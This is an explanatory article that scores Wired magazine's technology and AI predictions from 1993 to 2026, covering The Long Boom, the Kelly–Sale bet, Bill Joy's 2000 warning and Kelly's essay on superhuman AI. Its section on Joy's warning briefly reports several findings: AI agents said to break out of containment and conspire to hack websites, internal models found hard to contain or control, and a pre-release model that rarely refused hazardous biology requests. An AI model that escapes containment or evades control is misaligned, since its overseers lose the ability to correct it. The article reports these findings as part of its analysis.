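# Wired magazine's AI predictions and how its view of AI changed, 1993 to 2026

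## Wired in the 1990s and "The Long Boom"

Wired is an American magazine about technology and its effects on business, politics and culture. Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe founded it in San Francisco, and the first issue went on sale in January 1993, with Kevin Kelly, a former editor of the Whole Earth Review, as executive editor. Rossetto wrote in a short manifesto opening that issue that the "Digital Revolution" was whipping through people's lives "like a Bengali typhoon" while the mainstream press slept, and that the social changes ahead were so deep that their only parallel was probably the discovery of fire. Condé Nast bought the magazine in 1998 and still owns it. Katrina Heron followed Rossetto as editor in chief and led the magazine when it published Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies in 2000.

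Many of the predictions people remember as Wired's were the views of its essayists or of people its reporters interviewed, which the reporters themselves may not have shared. Editors wrote the cover lines to sell copies, and often left out the author's hedges. In the July 1997 cover story, "The Long Boom", Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden called their scenario "one possible future", but on the cover Wired promised "25 years of prosperity, freedom, and a better environment for the whole world". By early 1998, Wired's advertisement for reprints had no hedge at all: "The world is in the early stages of an unprecedented global boom". A mailing-list member copied out the advertisement in valis (1998), *What hath Wired wrought?*.

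### Scores and terms

Schwartz and Leyden were writing a scenario, which is a plausible story of one possible future, not a forecast. A prediction is a claim about the future that is specific enough for events to prove it right or wrong. Scoring a prediction requires knowing who made it, what they claimed and when it was supposed to come true. The verdict is then right, partly right, wrong, still open, or too vague to score. If a technology existed on the predicted date only in a narrow or unreliable form, the prediction counts as partly right. Most scenarios are too vague to score as a whole, but they often contain sentences that give dates and are specific enough to score.

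Framing is harder to score than predictions. It means what a writer treats as the main question about a technology, such as its promise, its danger or who profits from it. Wired's framing in the 1990s was mostly techno-optimism, the view that new technology will make most people better off if left largely unrestricted.

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do, such as understanding speech or making plans. In the early 1990s, many AI researchers still wrote their programs' rules by hand. In machine learning, engineers instead build software by fitting it to data. Generative AI, which most people first met through ChatGPT in 2022, is machine learning that produces text, images, code or other content on request. Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work.

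### AI in the magazine before 1997

AI was a minor subject in the early Wired, and its writers treated it either as a curiosity or as humanity's distant successor. Charles Platt took both approaches in 1995. In April he reported on the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges typed messages to hidden partners and tried to tell the programs from the people. Platt was one of the hidden people. The programs did not pass for human, and his article contained no forecast worth scoring. In October he interviewed Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected robots to match human intelligence by 2040 and then displace humans as the dominant form of life. Moravec was cheerful about this. As of 2026, his prediction is still open.

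Wired also ran a column called "Reality Check", in which the editors asked a handful of specialists when they expected a list of imagined technologies to arrive, and printed the year each specialist gave. The format was light, but it provided dated predictions from named people, which the magazine's longer essays often lacked.

### The scenario and its dated claims

Schwartz came to "The Long Boom" from scenario planning, which he had practised at the oil company Shell before he helped found Global Business Network, a consultancy. Scenario planners write several different stories about the future so that an organisation can test its plans against each. Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022) recounts that Schwartz found it more useful to ask "what did everybody else think" about the future than to ask what he thought himself. He and Leyden, Wired's managing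 editor, wrote a single story in the form of a history of the years 1980 to 2020. They wanted to spread a "radically optimistic meme", on the theory that people who expect decline become short-sighted and mean, and so help to bring it about.

"The Long Boom" argues that five waves of technology will arrive one after another: personal computers, telecommunications, biotechnology, nanotechnology and alternative energy. In its scenario, computers and networks raise productivity first, and the later waves keep growth going while reducing its harm to the environment. Governments deregulate, privatise, admit foreign investment and cut their deficits, which spreads the gains from country to country. Growth increases government revenue, giving politicians money to address old social problems. Voters who feel richer become more generous, and they also have a selfish reason to help others, since a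 network is worth more to each member as more people join it.

AI is not among the five waves, and the term never appears in the main text. This was an odd omission in the summer of 1997, since IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, that May. Schwartz and Leyden did predict machines that could read handwriting and translate speech, both classic problems in AI research, but they attributed these abilities simply to better computers.

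Their technical and economic claims are definite enough to score. The quantum computing claim takes its deadline from the end of the scenario.

| Claim by Schwartz and Leyden | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers recognise handwriting easily | 2000 | Machines read cheques and postal addresses, but not free handwriting in general | Partly right |
| A chip holds a billion transistors | Around 2010 | Intel sold one with 1.7 billion in 2006 | Right |
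| Simultaneous translation is reliable | 2015 | Microsoft was testing a spoken version, with frequent errors | Partly right |
| Quantum computing takes over from microprocessors | By 2020 | Quantum machines remained laboratory devices | Wrong |
| The world economy grows 6 percent a year | 2005 | It grew a little under 5 percent | Wrong |
| Humans land on Mars | 2020 | Nobody has gone | Wrong |

Schwartz and Leyden deserve only modest credit for their one clear success, the billion-transistor chip, because they were repeating the manufacturer's own plan. Andy Grove, then head of Intel, had told an industry audience in 1996 to expect such a chip by 2011. They were nearly right about handwriting. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, a 1998 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues, described a machine-learning system that was already reading several million bank cheques a day,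 but owners of the popular Palm handhelds still had to learn a simplified alphabet that the device could recognize.

The translation prediction came closer to its date than most people would have guessed in 1997. In December 2014, Microsoft opened a trial of Skype Translator, which handled spoken English and Spanish but was not reliable. Written translation also still contained many errors in 2015. When Google's engineers replaced their older translation software with a neural network in 2016, they reported cutting its errors by an average of 60 percent.

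The International Monetary Fund estimates world growth in 2005 at just under 5 percent when each country's output is weighted by what money buys there. At market exchange rates, the figure is closer to 4 percent. Neither reaches 6 percent, but both fit the looser claim in the book that Schwartz, Leyden and Joel Hyatt based on the article. As Knowledge at Wharton's *mapping out the next 20 year boom* quotes it, they thought "sustainable growth rates of between 4% and 6%" were possible, with low unemployment and no inflation. World growth then averaged under 4 percent in the 2010s. The period's main achievement in quantum computing was a Google processor that did not replace conventional microprocessors but in 2019 completed one specially chosen calculation faster than the company thought any ordinary supercomputer could.

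The social forecasts were less accurate, with one exception. David Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University and has been rereading the whole Wired archive, collected several that he found painful to read in 2023 in *The Curse of the Long Boom*. Schwartz and Leyden had Russia settling down by about 2005 with "few reasons to fear a retrenchment". They expected fossil fuels to stay in use until the middle of the century, but as clean fuels, and they expected Americans to welcome immigrants for the labor and brains they would bring to a growing economy. The exception, also on Karpf's list, was their claim that rising tax revenue would solve the American deficit problem by about 2000. The federal government did run surpluses in every fiscal year from 1998 to 2001, but tax cuts, recession and war then ended them.

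### Ten ways to spoil a boom

In a sidebar, Schwartz and Leyden listed ten "scenario spoilers", developments that could cut the boom short:

- a new cold war between China and the United States
- new technologies that fail to raise productivity
- a Russia that turns into a kleptocracy or to a threatening nationalism
- a breakdown of European integration
- climate change that disrupts the food supply
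- crime and terrorism bad enough to make the world pull back in fear
- a pollution-driven rise in cancer that overwhelms health systems
- soaring energy prices
- an uncontrollable plague
- a social and cultural backlash against progress

The list has become better known than the article. In *Revisiting the Long Boom*, Jason Kottke called it the most interesting part to read in hindsight. According to Karpf, it circulates on social media every year or so, to nervous laughter, because so much of it seems to have happened.

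In a 2022 essay, "The Great Progression", which Karpf quotes at length, Leyden wrote that all ten spoilers "did actually appear in some form" but "still did not stop the overarching story". He cited the internet's growth from 25 million users to 4 billion and the rise in China's output from under $1 trillion to $15 trillion, while 800 million of its people left extreme poverty. Apple, he wrote, was months from bankruptcy when "The Long Boom" came out and had since become the first company worth a trillion dollars, and the Dow Jones share index had climbed from 5,000 to 30,000. He conceded two misses, Mars and slow progress on climate change. According to Open Culture, Schwartz still expects human progress to continue through more "wars and panics and pandemics".

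This defence has some merit. The fall in extreme poverty, above all in Asia, is among the largest improvements in human welfare on record. *The end of the Long Boom* (Dunn, 2022) calls the article "a smug neoliberal fantasy", and anyone who dismisses it that way has to account for this improvement. But Leyden chose his evidence after the fact. His starting figure for the Dow comes from 1995, and the index was already near 8,000 by the month the article was published.

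Karpf's more basic objection is that no course of events could have counted against the boom if it would have counted as real without the ten spoilers and still counts as real with all ten. He cites the writer Dan Davies's rule that people who make no predictions never know what to be surprised by, and adds that people who reinterpret their old predictions so that they were always right learn nothing from them. He calls a scenario just "a prediction clad in fake mustache and jaunty hat". He also points out that Schwartz and Leyden did not weigh how likely the spoilers were or discuss how to prevent them, and he compares the sidebar to a passing mention of rain in an 11,000-word description of a picnic.

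Karpf is right about the defence, but he too readily agrees with Leyden that everything on the list came to pass. The spoilers were more specific than either of them allows. The plague was supposed to kill upward of 200 million people, while the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths from the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021. The wave of cancer never came, at least in the United States, where the cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991. Britain's departure from the European Union seriously set back European integration, but integration did not break down. The Russian spoiler came true almost exactly as written. The sidebar's record is therefore mixed, like that of the rest of the article, and all ten spoilers count as correct only with the qualifier "in some form".

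Karpf's verdict on scenarios is also unfair to the method itself. A planner who writes four incompatible stories can learn which of them is coming true. Schwartz and Leyden gave Wired's readers one story and a list of things that might go wrong with it, so readers had no other story to compare it with. Leyden has since repeated the exercise and expects a "Long Boom Squared" between 2025 and 2050, again with ten possible spoilers. In 2023 he began a project on the positive possibilities of generative AI, a technology the first Long Boom had left out.

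### Kelly's bet against Sale

Two years before "The Long Boom", Kelly had tested his optimism in a way that was much harder to reinterpret. Kirkpatrick Sale, a historian of the American left, had published *Rebels Against the Future*, a sympathetic history of the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. It ended with a warning that industrial civilisation would not last more than a few decades. Wired's June 1995 issue ran two hostile pieces on the book, a 3,500-word attack by the critic Jon Katz and a 5,500-word interview with Sale by Kelly. Karpf, in *the two bets*, could find no other book that the magazine had covered so heavily in thirty years.

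Kelly came to the interview with a cheque ready. He had long admired the economist Julian Simon's bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected growing scarcity to make five metals more expensive over ten years. Simon won in 1990, when the metals were cheaper than they had been a decade earlier, and Wired later celebrated him as "The Doomslayer". Karpf notes that when economists reran the wager over every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, Ehrlich's side won 63 percent of the time. Simon had picked a favourable decade, so his win is weak evidence about whether resources grow more abundant in the long run.

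Pressed for a date, Sale had none prepared. He recalled in *2020*, an essay for CounterPunch (2019), that he "blurted out" 2020 because it sounded familiar, like perfect eyesight, and seemed far away. He then improvised three conditions:

- Economic collapse: the dollar, the yen and the mark would be worthless, with a dislocation many times worse than the Depression of the 1930s.
- War between rich and poor: the poorest fifth or so of rich societies would rise in rebellion, and poor nations would rise against rich ones.
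- Environmental catastrophe: Australia, for example, would become unlivable because of the ozone hole, and much of Africa because of new diseases released by deforestation.

Kelly bet $1,000 that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to "a convergence of three disasters", as quoted in Elon University's database of early internet predictions. He and Sale both gave cheques to Bill Patrick, who had edited books by each man and later agreed to judge the bet.

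Patrick ruled on the last day of 2020, and *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (Kelly, 2021) published his decision in full. He gave the environmental round to Sale because, after that year's fires, floods and hurricanes, he found it hard to dispute that the world was at least "close to" global disaster. Kelly easily won the economic round, since the major currencies were sound and the Dow had just reached 30,000. Patrick called the round on war between rich and poor a toss-up with an edge to Sale, after weighing the rising middle classes of China and India against terrorism, the "forever wars", angry blue-collar voters and the riots of 2020. But Sale had bet that all three disasters would converge, so he needed to win every round. Patrick declared Kelly the winner and called the result "a squeaker".

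Kelly was right, and the result was less close than that. Patrick scored the environment by asking whether the world was close to disaster in general, but Sale had described continents that people could no longer live in. The blogger Rad Geek (2021), in *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad*, went back to Sale's words and found that none of the three conditions had come close to being met. More than 25 million people were living in Australia, for example, and over 1.3 billion in Africa. Even by Patrick's more generous scoring, there was no sign of the currency collapse, so the convergence Sale predicted was not close. Kelly did admit that "close" had been a poor word to bet on.

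Karpf prefers to ask whether the world had moved towards Sale's fears or Kelly's hopes, although the two men did not bet on that. He thinks it had moved towards Sale's fears, with worse environmental disasters, more inequality and less stability than in 1995. The question is reasonable, but the answer depends on the measure, since the climate has worsened while extreme poverty has fallen.

Sale told the Wired writer Steven Levy, "I cannot accept that I lost", arguing that the trajectory of disasters had brought the world closer to his prediction than to Kelly's. Kelly replied that it had been a gentleman's bet and that Sale "can only be classified as a cad". Sale had already weakened his case in November 2019, when he wrote in CounterPunch that "the collapse hasn't come yet" and that he could not guarantee that it would come the following year. According to Karpf, Sale admitted defeat about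 a year after the ruling and agreed to send a cheque to Kelly's chosen charity, the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking.

Kelly had meanwhile offered Sale double or nothing on the next 25 years, but Sale did not take up the offer. Kelly predicted that by 2045 poverty and wars between nations would be rare and most energy would come from renewable sources. Russia invaded Ukraine a little over a year later, but as of 2026 the prediction still has 19 years left.

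## Will machines surpass people? Bill Joy's warning and Kevin Kelly's denial

Wired was mostly enthusiastic about new technology for its first seven years. In April 2000 it published an essay by Bill Joy, who argued that three promising fields of research could lead to human extinction and that people should give up some of that research. Joy was an insider who had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, written software that became the Berkeley version of Unix, and helped design several microprocessors. In April 2017 Kevin Kelly took the opposite side in the same magazine, calling superhuman AI a myth.

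### From faster computers to relinquishment

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traced his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book that looked forward to people merging with robots. In the passage that troubled Joy most, the writer argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". The machines would therefore not need to seize power. Joy turned the page and found that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He showed the passage to friends, including the computer designer Danny Hillis, who replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

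Joy's own argument began with hardware. He had expected chips to run into physical limits around 2010, but in 1999 a physicist told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit parts, had become practical. He concluded that Moore's law, the exponential improvement of chips, could continue for another 30 years. By 2030, engineers would probably be building machines "a million times as powerful as the personal computers of today". He thought that would be enough power for an intelligent robot, and that it was then "only a small step" to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself.

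Copying also linked robotics to his other two worries, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule). Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a germ or a self-copying machine can multiply. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, while Joy thought the new technologies would need only knowledge, so small groups and even individuals could use them. He feared a "white plague", an engineered disease that kills selectively, and "gray goo", tiny replicators that outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust. A terrorist might release the plague on purpose, and a laboratory accident would be enough to release the goo.

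Joy saw no good defence. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the protective swarm of nanomachines proposed by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler might itself attack the biosphere. Joy thought the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He admitted that this would be hard to enforce, because companies were doing most of the work, commercial and military uses overlapped, and inspectors would have to intrude on privacy and trade secrets on an unprecedented scale. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary.

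Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 made an international rule. It is a poor example because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the treaty still has no inspection system that could have detected it.

In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil argued that the technologies Joy warned about were inevitable, and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were a better remedy than Joy's.

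### A million times a PC

Joy expected computers to become a million times as powerful in 30 years. A good personal computer in 2000 performed about one billion (10^9) operations a second, so a machine a million times as powerful would perform about 10^15. A million is very nearly 2^20, so his forecast required computing power to double 20 times in 30 years, or once every 18 months.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rates its H100 chip of 2022 at just under 10^15 operations a second and its B200 of late 2024 at about 2.25 × 10^15. By those figures, a single chip passed Joy's mark about six years early.

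But Nvidia's figures are for calculations on 16-bit numbers, which hold about three significant digits, while a PC in 2000 normally worked with 32 or 64 bits, or roughly seven to sixteen digits. Neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic, so chip designers have traded precision for speed. At 32 bits the B200 performs about 80 trillion operations a second, which is 80,000 times as many as the old PC and 8 percent of Joy's target. That is still about 16 doublings in 24 years, almost exactly the pace he expected. Nvidia also sells 72 of these chips in a rack that works as one computer, and the rack passes the target at 32 bits. Joy wrote of "machines, in quantity" and did not promise that they would be cheap or fit on a desk, so his forecast was right.

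Joy's reason for making the prediction was wrong. Molecular electronics never became the lucrative industry he expected within the decade, and chip makers used silicon transistors to reach the computing power he predicted. Joy also gave little argument for the step from computing power to intelligence. He wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, and that software was fragile. Machine learning later supplied much of that missing step by letting engineers turn more computing power into more ability.

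### What Joy left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an early reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They were surprised that such a warning had appeared in Wired, which had been "a cheerleader for the digital age". They accused Joy of tunnel vision. In the 1950s, futurists had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists a nuclear apocalypse. Both groups looked only at the technology and missed the protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties that slowed it to a crawl.

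Brown and Duguid expanded the argument a year later in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They recalled that in 1974 experts were still predicting 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there turned out to be about 100. Futurists, they wrote, tend to count "1, 2, 3, . . . one million", as if the steps in between would happen automatically. They also cited Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population would outrun food. His growth rates implied 256 times as many people by 2000 and only nine times as much food. In fact the population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up.

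Brown and Duguid answered the fear of self-replication more specifically, arguing that nothing copies itself in isolation. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and artificial replicators, according to the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, work only in carefully controlled surroundings. People can therefore fight a replicator by changing its environment, as they did with disease through hand washing and sanitary codes. Brown and Duguid conceded that replicators could still do terrible damage, but their argument implies that extinction is much harder to reach than Joy suggested.

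Brown and Duguid also misjudged where technology was heading. Their main evidence that society could stop a technology was the revolt against genetically modified crops, whose prospects seemed to be collapsing in 2000. But farmers increased their plantings from 44 million hectares in 2000 to about 190 million in 2019, according to ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology. Brown and Duguid did worse on AI, writing that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the common sense or language of a five-year-old. They joked that artificial life would pose no threat until it could enter a debate, take a class or survive a committee meeting. Current AI models debate well and pass university exams.

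They also pointed out that a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts. They thought Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the futures they feared by alarming people into action. If so, the absence of a disaster does not show that a warning was mistaken, which makes a warning as hard to refute as David Karpf found "The Long Boom" to be. In Joy's case, one can at least ask whether anyone reached the dangerous step and held back. With nanotechnology nobody did, because the technology did not arrive.

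### How the warning has fared

| Claim by Joy | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines are a million times as powerful as a PC of 2000 | 2030 | An AI chip passed the mark by 2024, at low precision | Right |
| Molecular electronics matures and becomes very lucrative | By 2010 | Chip makers stayed with silicon | Wrong |
| A breakthrough opens the way to molecular assemblers, which build products molecule by molecule | About 2020 | Nobody has built one | Wrong |
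| An intelligent robot is possible | 2030 | AI beats people at some mental work but not at all of it | Still open |
| Self-copying machines or engineered germs escape control | No date | No such disaster has occurred | Too vague to score |

AI has made the fear that knowledge alone would enable mass destruction more realistic. A capable model can explain biology to someone without training, so companies now let outside specialists look for dangerous answers before a release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such check, in which an early version of OpenAI's model, running without its outer layer of filters, rarely refused a category of hazardous request. OpenAI corrected this before the launch. The testers did not find a distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models.

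Training a leading AI model takes enormous data centres full of scarce chips, so AI does not fit Joy's picture of a technology that needs no large facilities or rare materials. In this respect it is more like the nuclear industry than like his white plague. The resemblance ends after training, because the finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy.

Joy thought software copying itself was mostly a nuisance that could at worst take down a network. He may have worried too little about it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that he and many other computer scientists used to tell people who feared an AI takeover that there would be plenty of warning signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and that the time to panic would be then. In September 2026 he wrote that "the wild prophecies have come true",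 referring to the warning signs and not the takeover.

In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Internal tests had shown that the models were hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop, which would be a form of relinquishment. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

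Only the employees who want to stop training are asking for relinquishment in Joy's sense, because a company that withholds a finished model can still train the next one, and its researchers keep learning how. The official response has been milder still. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments are voluntary and much closer to the oversight Kurzweil recommended than to anything Joy proposed. Joy had predicted that the obstacle to relinquishment would be a commercial race that would be very hard to end once it began.

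### Kelly's five heresies

Kelly did not think anyone could win a race to superhuman AI. In *The AI Cargo Cult: The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly (2017) identified five assumptions behind the fear of a takeover and answered each with what he called a heresy.

| Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than people at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | Partly right |
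| Engineers will make AI a general-purpose intelligence like the human one | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either | Wrong |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain copies of human thinking in other materials | Still open |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite | Still open |
| A superintelligence could solve most human problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | Right |

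Kelly's argument depends on his claim that intelligence has many dimensions. He wrote that technical people wrongly picture it as a ladder, with animals below humans and future machines above them. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus this way, he argued. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly thought machines would be just as uneven. They would exceed people in many respects, but "no one entity will do all we do better", just as no single machine beats an average person at running, lifting, cutting and every other physical task. He expected hundreds of alien kinds of mind and preferred to call them "extra-human".

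Kelly based his claim about general-purpose minds on an engineer's rule that no design can be the best at everything. By that rule, a mind that did everything would be adequate at many jobs and excellent at none. On silicon, he accepted that any computer can in theory imitate any other, but only with unlimited time and memory. He thought the material matters in real time, so a truly human-like mind would need something like living tissue.

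The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that all five heresies could be true and superintelligence could still arrive, because a machine need not be human-like or unlimited to outperform people. On the many dimensions of intelligence, he used an example from baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills, yet every major-league center fielder is better at it than Felten, because each is better at all of those skills. "Smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning in the same way. A reader commented that we know the component skills of baseball but not those of intelligence. That makes the comparison harder to carry out, but not meaningless.

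Kelly's rule about trade-offs has a similar weakness. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, argues that the trade-offs that constrain human cognition need not limit artificial superintelligences. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, while a company can add chips and electricity. In the copy of *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on Kelly's website, The Technium, his own list of possible minds includes two that are close to what he was telling readers not to expect: a "general problem-solving mind" and a mind that creates a greater mind, which then creates a greater one.

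### The evidence of 2026

Mathematics is the strongest evidence against Kelly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32 percent by the end of the year. Todd also writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics, in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI specialists, the median forecast for a feat of that kind was around 2054. A claimed AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, followed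 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, wrote that it was made with Anthropic's Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but had not yet looked into it.

Kelly's claim that a multi-purpose mind could not do specialised work very well has failed. The successes above could in principle have come from the narrow specialist minds he expected, but results from a single model, GPT-6 Astra, make that hard to maintain. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes results from a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model answered 98 percent correctly at under $3 a problem. It also beat human performance on 96 percent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a player can work out unfamiliar environments. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026),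 a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called the ARC-AGI-3 result impressive but denied that it proved general intelligence.

But the same generation of models is surprisingly poor at judging research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs. Experienced researchers had already rated the proposals and discussed their disagreements, and the final set included only judgements they felt strongly about. The best model agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for a coin toss. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026 and found that two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

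With only 92 pairs, random guessing will often score at least five points above or below 50 percent, so the differences between the models may be luck. Their distance from the human score is too large to be luck. The test has a bias because it rewards agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points. Still, other evidence supports the result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says the newest Astra has very high intelligence and "very low wisdom", solving extremely hard problems but then struggling to work out what the user wanted.

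A likely explanation is that a computer can check a proof, so engineers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones, but nobody can check a research proposal that way. Kelly was right that machine intelligence would be uneven, but wrong that unevenness makes comparison meaningless. Felten's prediction fits the evidence better. He expected machines to pass people gradually, in one dimension after another, with a long period in which each was ahead in some of them. Superhuman AI in the full sense had not publicly appeared by December 2026. Joy's date for an intelligent robot is still more than three years away, and AI's results in mathematics make it look much less fanciful than it did in 2017.

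Another claim Kelly made while arguing that intelligence has limits no longer holds. He said there was "zero evidence" of exponential growth in AI's abilities, by any measure, and he defined such growth as doubling at some regular interval. METR, a research group that tests AI models, now has a measure that fits his definition. It times human experts on software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), that length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. It was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for its successor, although the second figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66. The measure covers only one kind of work. METR's data also begin after Kelly wrote, so he may have been right at the time, and he allowed that things could change.

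Kelly asked why human intelligence might not already be at the maximum. In mathematics it clearly was not, though a ceiling may still exist far above it. His doubt about human-like minds in silicon is also unresolved, but it matters less than he thought, because AI companies succeeded without copying the brain.

Kelly's strongest argument was against "thinkism", his word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem quickly. Cells grow at their own pace, and even the cleverest physicists need a collider. Mathematics needs no laboratory, which helps to explain why AI has advanced so fast there. Biology is messier. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks because ordinary experiments fail, give conflicting results and produce ambiguous images, problems that tidier tests may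 miss. The wider economy has changed even more slowly. Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, found no large effect on economic output or employment by October 2026.

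## Can data replace theory? Chris Anderson's essay and the forecasts that followed

In "The End of Theory" (June 2008), Chris Anderson, then Wired's editor in chief, claimed in the magazine that scientists who had enough data could do without much of the thinking. Nine years later, Kevin Kelly argued almost the reverse in his complaint about "thinkism", saying that cleverness gets nowhere without data from the world. The cover line of Anderson's issue was bolder than his essay. According to Rusbridge (2008), in *The End of Science?*, the issue announced "The End of Science" and welcomed readers to the "Petabyte Age".

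### From imperfect models to "correlation is enough"

Anderson began with the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. A model here is a simplified account of how something works, such as Newton's laws of motion. Those laws fail at the scale of atoms, and Anderson thought quantum mechanics was also a caricature of something more complex. Scientists had needed models anyway, because a correlation (a tendency of two things to vary together) might be a coincidence unless someone could explain the mechanism behind it.

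Anderson next argued that data and computing power had become abundant. Companies like Google were handling petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). He concluded that "Correlation is enough" and that researchers could stop looking for models, feed the numbers into large computing clusters, and let algorithms find the patterns.

Anderson gave three main examples. Google ranked web pages by counting the links that led to them, without asking why one page was better than another. It translated between languages by matching phrases across huge collections of documents, without using rules of grammar. The biologist Craig Venter had sequenced the DNA in seawater and air, and found thousands of unknown species of microbes without knowing what they looked like or how they lived.

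Anderson made the modest claim that people can make useful predictions they cannot explain. From this he drew the radical conclusion that researchers no longer need the scientific method, in which they form a hypothesis, build a model and test it.

The modest claim was true long before computers. Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, point out that by about 1200 some astronomers could reliably predict solar eclipses from regularities in old observations. In the tenth century, Chinese doctors noticed that a mild case of smallpox protected people from a severe one, and they later inoculated people successfully without knowing that microbes existed. Most of Anderson's critics accepted the modest claim and objected to the radical one.

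### Where the theory was hiding

Anderson wrongly credited one of the essay's most quoted lines to Peter Norvig, Google's research director. The line updates Box's maxim to "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig calls this "a silly statement" that he did not make and does not believe. Wired's fact-checkers had asked him about a similar sentence before the essay came out, and he had replied with Box's original wording. He had meant that if a model is going to be wrong anyway, a computer might as well learn it quickly from data. When Norvig raised the essay with him later that summer, Anderson said, "I was going for a reaction."

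Learning from data always involves a model, which the misquotation left out. Norvig's example was a spelling corrector, which learns from data but relies on the assumption that a misspelling usually differs only slightly from the intended word. Even someone who sees 513 heads in 1,000 coin tosses and expects about half of the next tosses to be heads is assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold does not affect the coin.

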